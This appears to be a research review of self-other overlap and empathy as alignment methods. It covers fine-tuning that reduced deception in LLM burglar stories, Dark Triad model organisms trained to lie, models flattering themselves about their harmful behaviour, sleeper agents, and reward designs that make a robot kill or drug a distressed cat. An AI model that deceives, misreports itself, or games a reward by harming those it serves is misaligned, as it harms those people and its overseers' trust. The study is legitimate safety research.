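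Carauleanu has reported early evidence that overlap between self and other emerges in RL agents in small grid worlds. *Self-Other Overlap* compared agents that deceived another agent with agents that did not, also in a simple RL environment. The researchers measured how similar each agent's internal activity was when it dealt with itself and with the other agent. The non-deceptive agents consistently had more overlap on average, and this measure alone was enough to identify every agent correctly as deceptive or non-deceptive.

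Perfect sorting does not show that overlap makes agents honest. To mislead another agent, a deceiver has to respond differently to what it knows and what the other believes, so low overlap could be a consequence of deception. A commenter on Carauleanu's work asked for interventions to settle this kind of question. If raising or lowering overlap changed empathy but not unrelated abilities, that would be evidence that overlap affects empathy. The commenter also doubted that results from a three-by-three grid would carry over to the real world. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* describes an intervention that trains a network to increase its overlap, but this cannot show whether overlap would arise or last without the extra training.

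Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked in more detail inside small networks that learned a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross a landscape together. Each can hop forward, jump to catch a fly and regain energy, leap over rough ground, or give energy to the other. A character that runs out of energy is in distress and cannot move on. Since the screen scrolls only if both keep moving, Frog has a practical reason to help Toad.

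Wyrick generated about six million game states and wrote a function that labelled each with roughly the best action for Frog. The networks learned to reproduce these labels, so this was supervised learning and not RL. Wyrick trained 50 configurations and saved more than 3,500 snapshots of them during training. For each neuron, the study measured

mirror score = min(increase when Frog is in distress, increase when Toad is in distress)

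Each neuron's score is the smaller of the two increases, so a neuron scores highly only if it responds to both. The network's index is the average of these scores.

One network, which chose the labelled action 92% of the time, had four neurons in its first layer that responded to distress in either character. The clearest example had an average activity of 0.003 when neither character was in distress, 0.039 when only Toad was, 0.044 or 0.054 when only Frog was (the paper gives both figures), and 0.129 when both were. Wyrick interprets this as a shared representation of self and other that becomes stronger when the network cannot distinguish the two characters.

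A simpler explanation is that the neurons detect the number the game uses to encode distress. Frog appears in the network's input as a 4 and Toad as a 5 when they hop, but either becomes a 9 when in distress. A neuron that detected nines anywhere on the screen would respond to both characters, and more strongly to two nines than to one. For all four neurons, activity when both characters were in distress was only somewhat higher than the sum of the activity for each alone. The experiment therefore built much of the overlap into the input, so it provides little evidence about whether a network would find the similarity between its own distress and another's by itself.

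The connections to later layers are more informative. The four mirror-like neurons fed mainly into a unit that made Frog leap, which Wyrick describes as a self-preservation response. One route to helping bypassed these neurons and relied on others that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's. Another route combined both kinds, but its largest input came from a neuron that responded mostly to Toad. In this network, shared activity mainly supported self-protection, while helping depended heavily on telling the characters apart, as one would expect, since an agent must distinguish whose energy has run out to feed the right one.

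Wyrick did not report switching off any of these neurons. Doing so would show whether the network helps less without its mirror-like neurons or can help just as much by telling Frog from Toad. The paper also mentions a successful replication in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but gives no results from it.

In the training run that Wyrick plots, the mirror index rose sharply as soon as the network became reasonably competent, then declined steadily while its errors continued to fall. Wyrick suggests that shared representations are richest early in training, when the network most needs to be flexible. The pattern resembles the brief spillover that Byrnes expects, but it is not evidence that the network stopped caring about Toad, because the network helped as a result of being trained on labels that specified helping and had no reward of its own to generalise from.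 To test the unlearning argument directly, researchers would have to train an RL agent that is rewarded only for its own outcomes and track how much value it gives to another agent's distress during training.

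## Training a network to represent itself and others alike

If ordinary learning reduces the overlap between self and other, a designer could add a term to the training objective that keeps restoring it. Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio tried this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (December 2024). Their method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, adjusts a trained network until its internal activity when dealing with someone else resembles its activity when dealing with itself in a similar situation.

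Training a network to represent itself and others alike is meant to make it less deceptive, which is a narrower aim than making it care about others. Someone who wants an espresso machine has no reason to mislead himself about which room it is in. If Bob asks the network where the machine is, and it handles his question as it would handle its own, it should give him the answer it would give itself.

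### Kidney donors and people with psychopathy

The idea comes partly from brain scans of people who gave a kidney to a stranger, which fewer than 350 Americans do each year. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Cardinale and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 of these donors with 27 similar people who had not donated. In the donors' anterior insula, responses to their own pain and to a stranger's pain overlapped more than in the non-donors, and so did responses to the threat of pain.

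O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, looked at finer patterns of brain activity in 29 donors and 28 controls. Participants watched a stranger receive painful pressure on the thumbnail and later received it themselves. The researchers trained a program to tell painful from harmless trials using brain activity from a person's own trials, then tested it on activity recorded when that person watched the stranger. They also did the reverse. The program can only succeed if the two patterns share something, and it did better with donors than with controls in several regions, including the anterior insula.

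The researchers also repeated the watching trials after asking everyone to imagine how the stranger felt. The difference between donors and controls then disappeared for pain but remained for the fearful wait before it. As in Meffert's experiment on psychopathy, the groups differed partly in whether they empathised without being asked.

The two papers analyse the same scanning data, so they amount to one piece of evidence. The researchers scanned the donors after the donation, and the experience of surgery might have changed how the donors respond to pain. Christian Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes the researchers' caution that the findings may not apply to less exceptional people.

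The evidence on psychopathy is more mixed. *Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy* (2020) linked psychopathic traits to less similar patterns for felt and observed pain, but in only 21 people. Carauleanu and colleagues also cite *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), in which Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners as they imagined injuries happening to themselves or to someone else. According to the review *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, men with stronger interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula when they imagined another person being hurt. The strength of a response to pictures is little evidence of how closely it matches the response to real pain. In female prisoners, *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity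 during pain perception and perspective-taking* found no significant relation between psychopathy scores and the strength of brain responses, only differences in how activity in brain regions varied together.

Neuroscientists also disagree about how much the brain's responses to felt and observed pain have in common. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* identified one pattern that tracked people's own pain and another for their response to other people's. Each was very accurate for its own kind of pain and no better than chance for the other. However, *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2024) found that a pattern developed for physical pain could distinguish whether people were looking at painful or harmless images. The same group's later paper, *Individual differences in vicarious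 pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025), calls the evidence inconsistent and suggests that differences in methods or participants might explain why.

Carauleanu and colleagues infer the link between self-other overlap and honesty from separate studies in which altruists lied less when a lie would hurt someone, and people with psychopathic traits deceived others more. But a third trait, such as concern for others, might produce both high overlap and honesty in people. In that case, raising overlap in a network would not make it honest. The human findings are a reason to try the method, but only experiments on networks can show whether it works.

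### One layer, two prompts

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer before choosing the next word. Self-other overlap fine-tuning compares these activations for two nearly identical prompts:

1. The researchers write a prompt in which "you" plan to steal some item and have to recommend a room to yourself. They then write the same prompt about Bob, who plans to steal the item, with the recommendation going to him.
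2. They run the model on both prompts and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. They calculate how far apart the two sets of activations are.
4. They adjust a small set of added weights to bring them closer, then repeat with other items and wordings.

The quantity that training reduces is the mean squared error

loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

where the average runs over all the numbers in the layer's output. If a layer produced only three numbers, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for "you" and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 for Bob, the loss would be 0.8²/3, or about 0.21. Training would shrink the difference in the middle number.

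Training neither shows the model honest answers nor rewards it for giving them, so any change in its answers is more interesting than it would be after ordinary training on honest replies. But the loss does not specify whether the model should come to treat Bob as it treats itself or treat itself as it treats Bob. The model could also reduce the loss by paying less attention to who the prompt is about.

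### Fewer lies to a burglar

The test used a longer story with the same characters. The model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains something cheap, such as a plastic fork, and another contains something expensive, such as an espresso machine. Only the model knows which room holds which item. Its goal in the story is to steal the expensive item and keep others from getting it. Bob wants that item too and asks where it is. If the model recommends the room with the cheap item, the researchers count the answer as deceptive.

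They trained Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and CalmeRys-78B, which have about 7, 27 and 78 billion weights. They repeated the training five times for each model with different random seeds and tested every trained version on 250 stories with rooms and items that had not appeared in training. All the training took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

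| Story | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Seven variations, before | 56.7 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Seven variations, after | 12.4 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| Treasure hunt, before | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Treasure hunt, after | 99.7 | 0 | 0 |
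| Escape room, before | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Escape room, after | 59.2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The training greatly reduced deceptive answers in the burglar story. A model that picked rooms at random would answer deceptively half the time, so the training cannot have produced such low rates merely by confusing the models about which room to name. Asking the models to be honest to Bob made almost no difference, though the story that followed still gave them the goal of keeping the item from him.

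The seven variations changed Bob's name, the description of the goal, the wording of the final question, or some combination of these. In the other two stories, the model and Bob compete for a treasure in one and for the key to an escape room in the other. The two larger models became almost entirely honest in both. Mistral still misled Bob in nearly every treasure hunt, although that story is structured very much like the burglar story.

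An earlier version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, from a 2024 workshop, gives a further reason for caution about Mistral, the smallest model. In that version, the researchers matched the model's output probabilities for the two prompts instead of the activations at one layer. Mistral's deceptive answers to the burglar story fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, much like the later result. But the pattern on the other two stories was reversed, with deception falling from 98.4% to 57.8% in the treasure hunt and only from 100% to 94.6% in the escape room. If Mistral had learned a general reluctance to mislead people, the results should not depend so much on which story the researchers used or where in the network they applied the loss.

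Carauleanu and colleagues note that the larger models improved most, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The three models come from different developers, and the two larger ones were trained at nine times Mistral's learning rate. All three are small or old by 2026 standards, and none is a reasoning model. The results all come from the group that invented the method, so an independent replication on a current model would be very useful.

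Other abilities declined only modestly. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation scored out of 10, Mistral stayed at 7.3, while Gemma fell from 8.8 to 8.4 and CalmeRys from 9.0 to 8.5.

### Was overlap responsible?

If overlap produces honesty, the models whose overlap rose most should have become the most honest. To check this, the researchers measured the gap between the two sets of activations throughout each network, not just at the layer they had trained. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's information separately. Across the MLP layers, the average gap fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys.

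In Gemma, the gap between self and other representations was 0.527 both before and after training, although the model's deceptive answers dropped by more than 90 percentage points. Because this measurement showed no change, the researchers then looked at the attention layers, where the average gap had shrunk from 11 to 7.7. Some of that decrease was bound to occur, because the average includes the attention output that training had directly targeted.

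The two versions of the Mistral experiment do not show a simple relationship between the internal gap and deception either. Matching the outputs cut the gap by 56% and matching one layer cut it by 27%, yet the two models deceived at nearly the same rate on the burglar story. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to how honest a model has become. Overlap could still have a causal role, because some layers may matter much more than others.

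A control with different prompt pairs would test the explanation more directly. The researchers could train a model to give similar activations for Alice and Bob, with no "you" in either prompt, and see whether it still stopped misleading Bob. If it did, the reduction in deception would come from something other than self-other overlap, such as general damage to the model's ability to track competing characters.

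### The deception game

The RL experiment used a game with two agents, blue and red, and two landmarks, one the goal and the other a fake. Both agents earn reward for approaching the goal, but only blue can tell which landmark is the goal, so red follows blue. If red reaches the fake landmark, it is trapped.

The researchers trained two versions of blue for 40,000 episodes each. The deceptive version earned extra reward when red was near the fake landmark, and it learned to lead red there before going on to the goal. The honest version did not get this extra reward and went straight to the goal with red behind it.

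To measure overlap, they compared blue's activations in two situations. In the "self" situation, red was too far away for blue to see. In the "other" situation, they edited blue's input so that red appeared nearby, and left everything else the same. They then continued to train the deceptive agent for 10,000 episodes with an additional loss:

loss = average of (A_self − A_other)² + average of (v − v_old)²

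Here v is the velocity blue's network outputs, and v_old is the velocity the original deceptive agent would have output for the same input. The first term makes the two sets of activations more similar. The second preserves blue's ability to play, since an agent could also make its activations match by ignoring its input.

The researchers counted how often blue moved towards the fake landmark when red was in view, using a range of thresholds for what counts as a deceptive move. Over eight random seeds, the retrained agent behaved much more like the honest agent than the deceptive one, as intended, even though it could still earn extra reward by trapping red.

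The way they defined overlap suggests a simple explanation. Blue's velocity depends only on the activations in its last hidden layer, h:

v = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed once training ends. If h is the same whether red is in view or not, v must be the same too. An agent with perfect overlap therefore moves exactly as it would if red were not there. The second term of the loss seems to preserve the way the deceptive agent moved when alone, when it had nobody to lure. Together, the two terms train blue to act as if it were alone, which means going to the goal. Red benefits because following blue happens to be good for it.

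The same explanation covers why average overlap alone could separate deceptive agents from honest ones, with 94% accuracy from 100–500 episodes and 100% from longer samples. The deceptive agent has to react to red to trap it, while the honest agent has little reason to react to red. The measure may be detecting how much blue responds to red, whether that response helps or harms red.

Two hypothetical cleaning robots each have a single internal unit that controls steering. In the first robot, the unit's activity is 0.2 when no cat is in view and 0.9 when there is one, which makes the robot swerve. In the second, the activity is 0.2 in both cases, and the robot hits the cat. By this measure, the second robot has perfect overlap and the first does not. Yoshida and Man's agents, which carried food to a hungry partner, would also score lower because they noticed the partner.

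The measurements in the kidney donors, by contrast, compared a person's response to their own pain with their response to someone else's, so a person who ignored other people would have scored low. An equivalent for the game would compare blue's activations when blue is about to be trapped with its activations when red is. That would need a version in which the fake landmark can trap either agent. The researchers could also add a situation where red needs rescuing, to distinguish an agent that cares about red from one that has learned to disregard it.

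### The sandwich problem

An AI assistant has to distinguish its own situation, wishes and knowledge from the user's at every step. If a user asks for a sandwich, for example, it should make one for her and not for itself. A system that really represented itself and the user alike could not make this distinction, and Byrnes thinks the problem is serious enough to rule out self-other overlap as an approach to alignment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this confusion by having their robot fetch coffee for the person instead of adopting her desire for coffee.

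The objection is that a loss that reduces every difference between self and other reduces both the differences that serve deception and those that serve help. To lie to Bob about where the espresso machine is, a model has to represent that he does not know where it is, and it often has to represent the same thing to help him.

*The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation* describes similar findings from studies of people. Too much overlap with a suffering person left observers preoccupied with their own distress, so they withdrew instead of helping. Young children who see someone upset may crawl into a parent's lap to comfort themselves, but they become more likely to help as they come to see themselves as separate from others.

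Carauleanu and colleagues accept that many tasks require distinguishing self from other, but reply that their method preserves the useful distinctions. In the game, the term that keeps blue's velocity close to its old one limits how much training can change its behavior. They compare this term to a standard penalty in language-model training that keeps a model from changing too much from its original version. Their own language-model training had no such term, but they trained only one layer, using prompts about a single type of situation. They expect to add a similar term in larger experiments.

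The evidence that the language models could still tell themselves from Bob comes from a test called Perspectives. The model and Bob are on a game show and find the same kind of object in different rooms. Bob says where he saw his, and the host asks the model where Bob thinks the object is. Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, before and after training, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

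This does show that training had not merged the characters completely, because a model that could no longer tell Bob's experience from its own would have named its own room at least some of the time. But the story states which room Bob mentioned, so the model can find the answer by looking for the sentence about Bob. The test is also about what Bob believes, whereas the sandwich problem is about what he wants. CalmeRys, the only model that got worse on Perspectives, had also become the most honest. With three models this could be a coincidence, though it is the trade-off we would expect if Byrnes's objection is right.

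The main results can't settle the dispute, because all the stories about deception give Bob and the model the same goal. A model that confuses Bob with itself will recommend the room it would choose for itself, the one with the espresso machine. An honest model will recommend the same room, and the researchers count both answers as honest.

Two of Mistral's answers after training, which the researchers chose as examples, seem to reflect confusion more than honesty. In one, it correctly directs Bob to the dining room, then adds, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." In the other, it recommends the playroom partly because a gaming computer is likely to be where people use it most, although the story included the computer's location. Mistral doesn't mention in either explanation that Bob asked a question and deserves a true answer. However, two examples prove little,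 and a model's written explanations are unreliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

A small change to the story would separate the two possibilities. Suppose Bob has broken in with a takeaway meal and asks where the fork is, but the model still wants the espresso machine. An honest model would send him to the bedroom, while one that treats Bob's wishes as its own would send him to the dining room. This is the sandwich problem as a multiple-choice question, and it would take little more work than the original test.

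On the current data, the researchers' reply holds for light training on a narrow set of prompts, since the models kept most of their general ability and could still report Bob's belief. It doesn't yet extend to their more ambitious plans, such as replacing "you" and "Bob" with the markers for "assistant" and "user", or increasing the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents the user's. Both would bring the method closer to alignment in general, but they would also apply the loss to the distinction between assistant and user, which an assistant needs to make the sandwich for the right person.

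The method might also prevent a model from hiding another objective behind good behaviour in training. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that such a deception would be harder to maintain for a model that distinguishes less between itself and others. Their experiments did not involve a model with a hidden objective, since the story itself assigned the goal of stealing. They plan to try the method on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to conceal harmful behaviour, which would be a much more demanding test than the burglar story.

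### Is there a self in a language model?

The method assumes that a language model has a distinctive way of representing itself, which training can extend to others. The self is easy to locate in an RL agent with a body, because the agent controls one thing in the world and is rewarded for what happens to it. But in the burglar story, "you" is a character with a goal that the model was given one sentence earlier.

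Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) provide some evidence about the effect of that word in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. They then asked the models to write one of the names beside each word. On the public chat sites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired the pleasant words with their own names and the unpleasant ones with their competitors'.

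GPT-4o showed no such preference when the researchers used it through the API. There, no system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, and it readily agreed that it was a version of Claude, so the researchers could assign it an identity. The table shows the percentage of words that GPT-4o sorted in favour of GPT, where 50% means no preference.

| Identity in the opening instruction | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
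|---|---|---|
| Public chat site | 90.1 | 98.4 |
| None | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| ChatGPT | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| The competitor | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When the instruction identified GPT-4o as Claude, GPT-4o almost always favoured Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched its preference to Claude when identified as Claude, but had no clear preference when identified as GPT. The effect also occurred with Kingo, a model the researchers invented, so it did not depend on anything the models had learned about a competitor.

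Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play because instructing the models to be neutral did not produce the sharp change they would expect from role-play. Gemini's preference did not change at all. The control is suggestive, but a model playing ChatGPT may also play it as unable to suppress its bias. On either reading, the models have a representation of "me" that affects their judgments, and a single line of text can determine whom it refers to.

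That makes the results of overlap training harder to interpret. The training may have changed how a model treats whoever is in the place of "me". If so, the effect should carry over when the model acts as an assistant under its own name. Or the training may have changed only how the model relates two characters in stories about theft. Mistral failed in the treasure hunt, which suggests the narrower change for that model. The two larger models succeeded there, which is consistent with either explanation.

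Any two prompts with different words will produce somewhat different activations, so the measured gap between the activations for "you" and for "Bob" does not show that the models had a distinct self to begin with. Researchers would need to compare that gap with the gap between "Alice" and "Bob". If the first were no larger than the second, this measure would not distinguish "you" from any other character.

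More recent models can describe their own behaviour fluently, which might seem to require a detailed representation of themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether these descriptions are really about the model that gives them. They measured how often 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a rule, in many conditions. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be perfect.

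When models predicted their own behaviour from only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour, and other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The most advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was particular to themselves. Models often did behave distinctively, and in some tests most of the variation in a model's behaviour was not shared with the others.

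So when these models describe themselves, they mostly describe AI assistants. In that limited sense, self and other already overlap without special training, although the "other" is another AI system, not a human. The finding concerns only what models can report, and a network might have a distinctive internal representation of itself that it cannot put into words. Blandfort and Pawar found that further training on records of a model's own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but the improvement did not transfer broadly to other behaviours, and the training also changed the behaviour being predicted.

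Asking about "you" reliably changed the models' answers in only one way, by making them more flattering. The models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. This gap makes their statements less accurate, so it is a more natural target for overlap training than the distinction between a model's own sandwich and the user's. Researchers could pair questions about "you" with questions about a capable AI agent, train the activations to match, and see whether the gap closes. Since changing either set of activations can reduce the loss, they would also need to check that the model had become more candid about itself, and not just more flattering about other agents.

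## What goes wrong when human empathy is the target

Overlap training, shared pain and imagined swaps all copy something that people do. But some people use their understanding of others to exploit them, and even sincere sympathy can go to the wrong person or make an observer look away. An agent that copied human empathy faithfully would have these faults too.

### Understanding without concern

Psychologists use the name "Dark Triad" for three traits that often occur together: narcissism (grandiosity and a sensitive ego), Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness). Lulla, Collins and colleagues (*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, 2026) measured these traits in 318 people and then tried to produce them in language models.

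The participants filled in one questionnaire about the three traits and another about empathy, with separate scores for understanding, sympathy and pleasure in other people's suffering. They also played a game in which they knew the payoffs and sent a message to someone who did not. In three rounds, lying earned the participant more at the receiver's expense. In the other three, telling the truth helped the receiver at little or no cost to the participant.

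People scored higher for psychopathy if they reported little sympathy and some pleasure in others' suffering. Their ratings of how well they understood others did not improve the prediction. People scored higher for narcissism if they lied more in the game and rated themselves as better at reading others, which looked more like using insight selfishly. But the statistical model behind this result predicted new participants' narcissism worse than guessing the average would. Narcissists may also overrate their insight, since participants rated their own ability and were not tested on it.

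To produce the traits in language models, the researchers trained the models to give the most extreme answers to questionnaires that psychologists use to measure those traits. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items, and none of the sets included instructions to deceive anyone. The researchers trained seven models this way, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then gave them tests from the human study. The table shows averages across the models. In the second column, 5 means the least pleasure in others' suffering. The last column shows the share of dilemmas in which a model accepted a harmful act that even its consequences could not justify.

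| Version | Self-rated understanding (1–5) | No pleasure in suffering (1–5) | Selfish lies | Helpful truths | Unjustified harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.62 | 4.64 | 34% | 80% | 22% |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 | 54% | 60% | 40% |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 | 51% | 67% | 50% |

The Machiavellian versions rated their understanding of others as highly as the originals did, but they lied more and accepted far more harm. A designer who checked only for understanding would have missed the change.

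The first two columns are weaker evidence, because a model trained to answer questionnaires like a manipulator will probably answer the next questionnaire the same way. The results on lies and dilemmas are more informative, although those tests were also short forced choices. The training also made the models poor at following ordinary instructions, so they are not realistic examples of a dangerous assistant. Giving them false-belief tests before and after training would show whether their understanding of others survived, not just their own rating of it.

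### The case against empathy as a moral guide

The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom disagree that adding empathy is the remedy, even if callous people and callous models lie more. In *Against Empathy* (2011), Prinz defines empathy as feeling an emotion that we take another person to have, and Bloom uses the word in much the same way in an essay for Boston Review. They are therefore criticizing affective empathy. Both view concern for others, which Bloom calls compassion, more favorably.

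Sharing a person's feelings and being concerned for them can lead to different responses when the person's feelings and interests diverge. In one of Prinz's examples, a drug addict feels euphoric after another dose. Someone who shared the addict's feeling would be glad, while someone concerned for the addict would be worried. Similarly, a robot that shared a cat's pleasure in chewing a poisonous plant would let it keep chewing.

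Prinz and Bloom both object that empathy favours people who resemble the observer. Prinz cites a brain-imaging study by Xu and colleagues in which white and Chinese participants responded more strongly to pain in members of their own group. This bias could be worse in an AI system. If Millidge is right that concern weakens as others become less similar to the agent, the system might respond more readily to another AI than to any human.

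Empathy also favours people we can picture as individuals. In an experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants read about a patient waiting for treatment. Most of those led to empathise with her chose to move her up the queue, past people who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. The participants knew about these other people but had no details to help imagine them.

Empathy also doesn't grow with the number of victims. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people feel little compassion for victims described as a mass. According to Prinz, other work by Slovic suggests that people feel less empathy for two identifiable victims than for one, so the problem starts well before the numbers become too large to picture. Bloom thinks this distorts public policy. If a vaccination programme causes visible side effects in a few named children, people empathise with them rather than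 with the thousands it protects from illness, whom nobody will ever identify.

Bloom adds that sharing pain wears people out. He describes brain scans of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk who could meditate on suffering either with warmth or by trying to share it. Ricard said that the sharing "very quickly became intolerable to me". In experiments led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, training people to share others' suffering made them feel worse, while training in compassion improved their mood and made them more altruistic. These experiments are better evidence than Ricard's report, and they suggest that people can want to help someone without feeling that person's pain, which is what an engineer would want from an agent.

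Bloom also cites a review in which differences in empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in aggression. Lulla and colleagues found a much stronger link between low sympathy and psychopathy, but both scores came from questionnaires that participants filled in about themselves, and the questions may partly have measured the same thing.

### Can reflection correct the bias?

In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) concede most of these limits but argue that people can partly correct them. In their view, empathising means imagining what someone feels without feeling it. People often do this automatically but can also do it on purpose. Someone who notices that she is ignoring a beggar because he is dirty can decide that dirt does not make his suffering matter less, and then try to imagine what he feels.

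The same approach extends to large groups. A person can imagine the suffering of one arbitrary member, remind herself that every other member's suffering is just as real, and conclude that her concern should grow in proportion to the size of the group. Persson and Savulescu expect this to increase her concern, but by less than it should.

Persson and Savulescu also doubt that concern could replace empathy. Understanding alone does not make people care, and Bloom does not explain what else would. Concern also seems to have the same biases as empathy, since people worry more about a friend than a stranger, and more about one child than about a thousand. Persson and Savulescu think this is because concern usually comes from empathy. Prinz claims that concern is less tied to similarity and closeness, but he leaves the argument for this to the reader. Singer's training experiments give Prinz's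 side some support, since they increased altruism without making people share distress.

In *How the case against empathy overreaches*, Betzler (2023) objects that evidence of partiality in people's empathy describes what they tend to do and does not by itself settle what role empathy should have in their lives. This is a fair point about friendship, where partiality may be appropriate, but it helps less with an assistant that serves millions of people and has to decide whose interests count.

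Another reply is that people could empathise more widely but often don't want to. In the card experiment by Scheffer and colleagues, healthy participants usually chose to describe a refugee child's appearance rather than attend to the child's feelings. They seem to have avoided empathising even though they were able to. If avoidance explains much of the bias, changing people's reasons to empathise might reduce it. But one task with a photograph cannot show that avoidance also explains how people respond to large numbers of victims. People may hold back when many victims threaten to overwhelm them, or they may be unable to picture more than one or two people at once.

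An artificial agent can easily be designed to take account of how many people it helps. Hewson's objective for kindness adds up everyone's expected reward, so helping a thousand people counts a thousand times as much as giving the same help to one. This builds in the adjustment that Persson and Savulescu ask people to make by reflection. Training data could still bring the bias back. If people rate an answer more highly when it favours a named patient, a reward model trained on their ratings will probably learn to do the same.

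### How sympathy misfires

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes discusses some faults that follow from the way sympathy rewards an observer. The table applies the formula for his proposed circuit (attitude × importance × perceived feeling) to a suffering friend, with made-up numbers.

| What the observer does | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and does nothing | 1 × 2 × (−3) | −6 |
| Relieves the suffering | 1 × 2 × 0 | 0 |
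| Looks away and thinks of something else | circuit off | 0 |
| Stops seeing the friend as a person | circuit off | 0 |
| Decides that the friend is mostly fine | 1 × 2 × (−1) | −2 |
| Decides that the friend is unimportant | 1 × 0.5 × (−3) | −1.5 |
| Comes to see the friend as an enemy | −1 × 2 × (−3) | +6 |

Looking away earns as much of this reward as helping does, usually with less effort, and turning against the friend earns even more. Byrnes thinks that people do all of these things, often without noticing, because they drift towards whichever thought feels better. They may look at a person's deformity instead of the face, come to see someone as a machine that goes through motions without wanting anything, or decide that a victim deserved to suffer.

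Byrnes thinks the main puzzle is why people keep paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that anxiety can hold their attention against their will. Love also helps, as does the pleasure of being someone others would admire for their compassion. An engineer who copied only human sympathy would leave out these other motives, which make up for sympathy's weaknesses.

An artificial agent need not have every weakness in the table. A designer can set the attitude and the importance as constants, as Albarracin and colleagues did with λ, so that the agent cannot learn to hate someone. The perceived feeling is harder to hold constant because it has to come from the agent's cameras or learned model, so the agent could still reduce its distress by looking away.

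Sympathy can also do harm when the observer wants to help. People may put a friend in a situation that they themselves would enjoy but the friend would hate, which is the same golden-rule mistake that Empathic DQN makes. Sympathy for one person can lead an observer to neglect someone else, or to relieve that person's distress today in a way that leaves them worse off next month.

Because sympathy responds to how someone seems to feel, people can exploit it by faking emotion. Prinz cites research in which jurors gave harsher sentences when victims were visibly emotional and lighter ones when defendants showed regret. How well someone expresses emotion is poor evidence of what happened or who was responsible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector exploits a caring agent through its moves, but an agent that reads emotions could also be exploited by anyone able to cry on demand. For example,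 if a household robot did whatever stopped a child crying, the child would soon learn to cry to get what they wanted.

The opposite error is sympathy for things that cannot suffer. Byrnes gives the example of someone who works to improve the welfare of teddy bears. He thinks Blake Lemoine, who tried to help Google's LaMDA chatbot, made the same mistake. Other cases are less clear. People disagree about whether insects are sentient, and whoever is wrong is either neglecting suffering or wasting effort. A robot whose sympathy depended on detecting faces might rescue a doll from a burning house and leave behind a tortoise that had pulled its head into its shell.

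### Ending distress by ending or altering the distressed

An agent can end someone's distress by killing them or by changing them so that they no longer feel it. Whether an optimising agent has a reason to do either depends on how its designer writes the objective.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point at every step when a cat is distressed and gets nothing otherwise. If the cat is distressed a tenth of the time and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the robot's expected return with the cat alive is −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. A dead cat is never distressed, so the cat's death would raise the robot's expected return to 0.

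Adding a point for every step when the cat is content removes the robot's reason to kill the cat, but gives the robot a reason to drug it. If the cat is content for the other nine tenths of the time, its future is now worth (0.9 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.99) = 80 points, which the robot would lose if the cat died. A cat that a drug kept permanently content would be worth 100.

A drive-based reward can have a similar flaw. In Yoshida and Man's formula, a partner with an energy of −0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the agent's own drive. With k = 100, five meals that bring the partner back to its set point give the agent a total reward of 12.5. If a designer removed the partner's term from the sum when the partner died, the death would give the agent the same 12.5 at once. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, the episode ended if the partner starved, so the agents could not gain reward this way.

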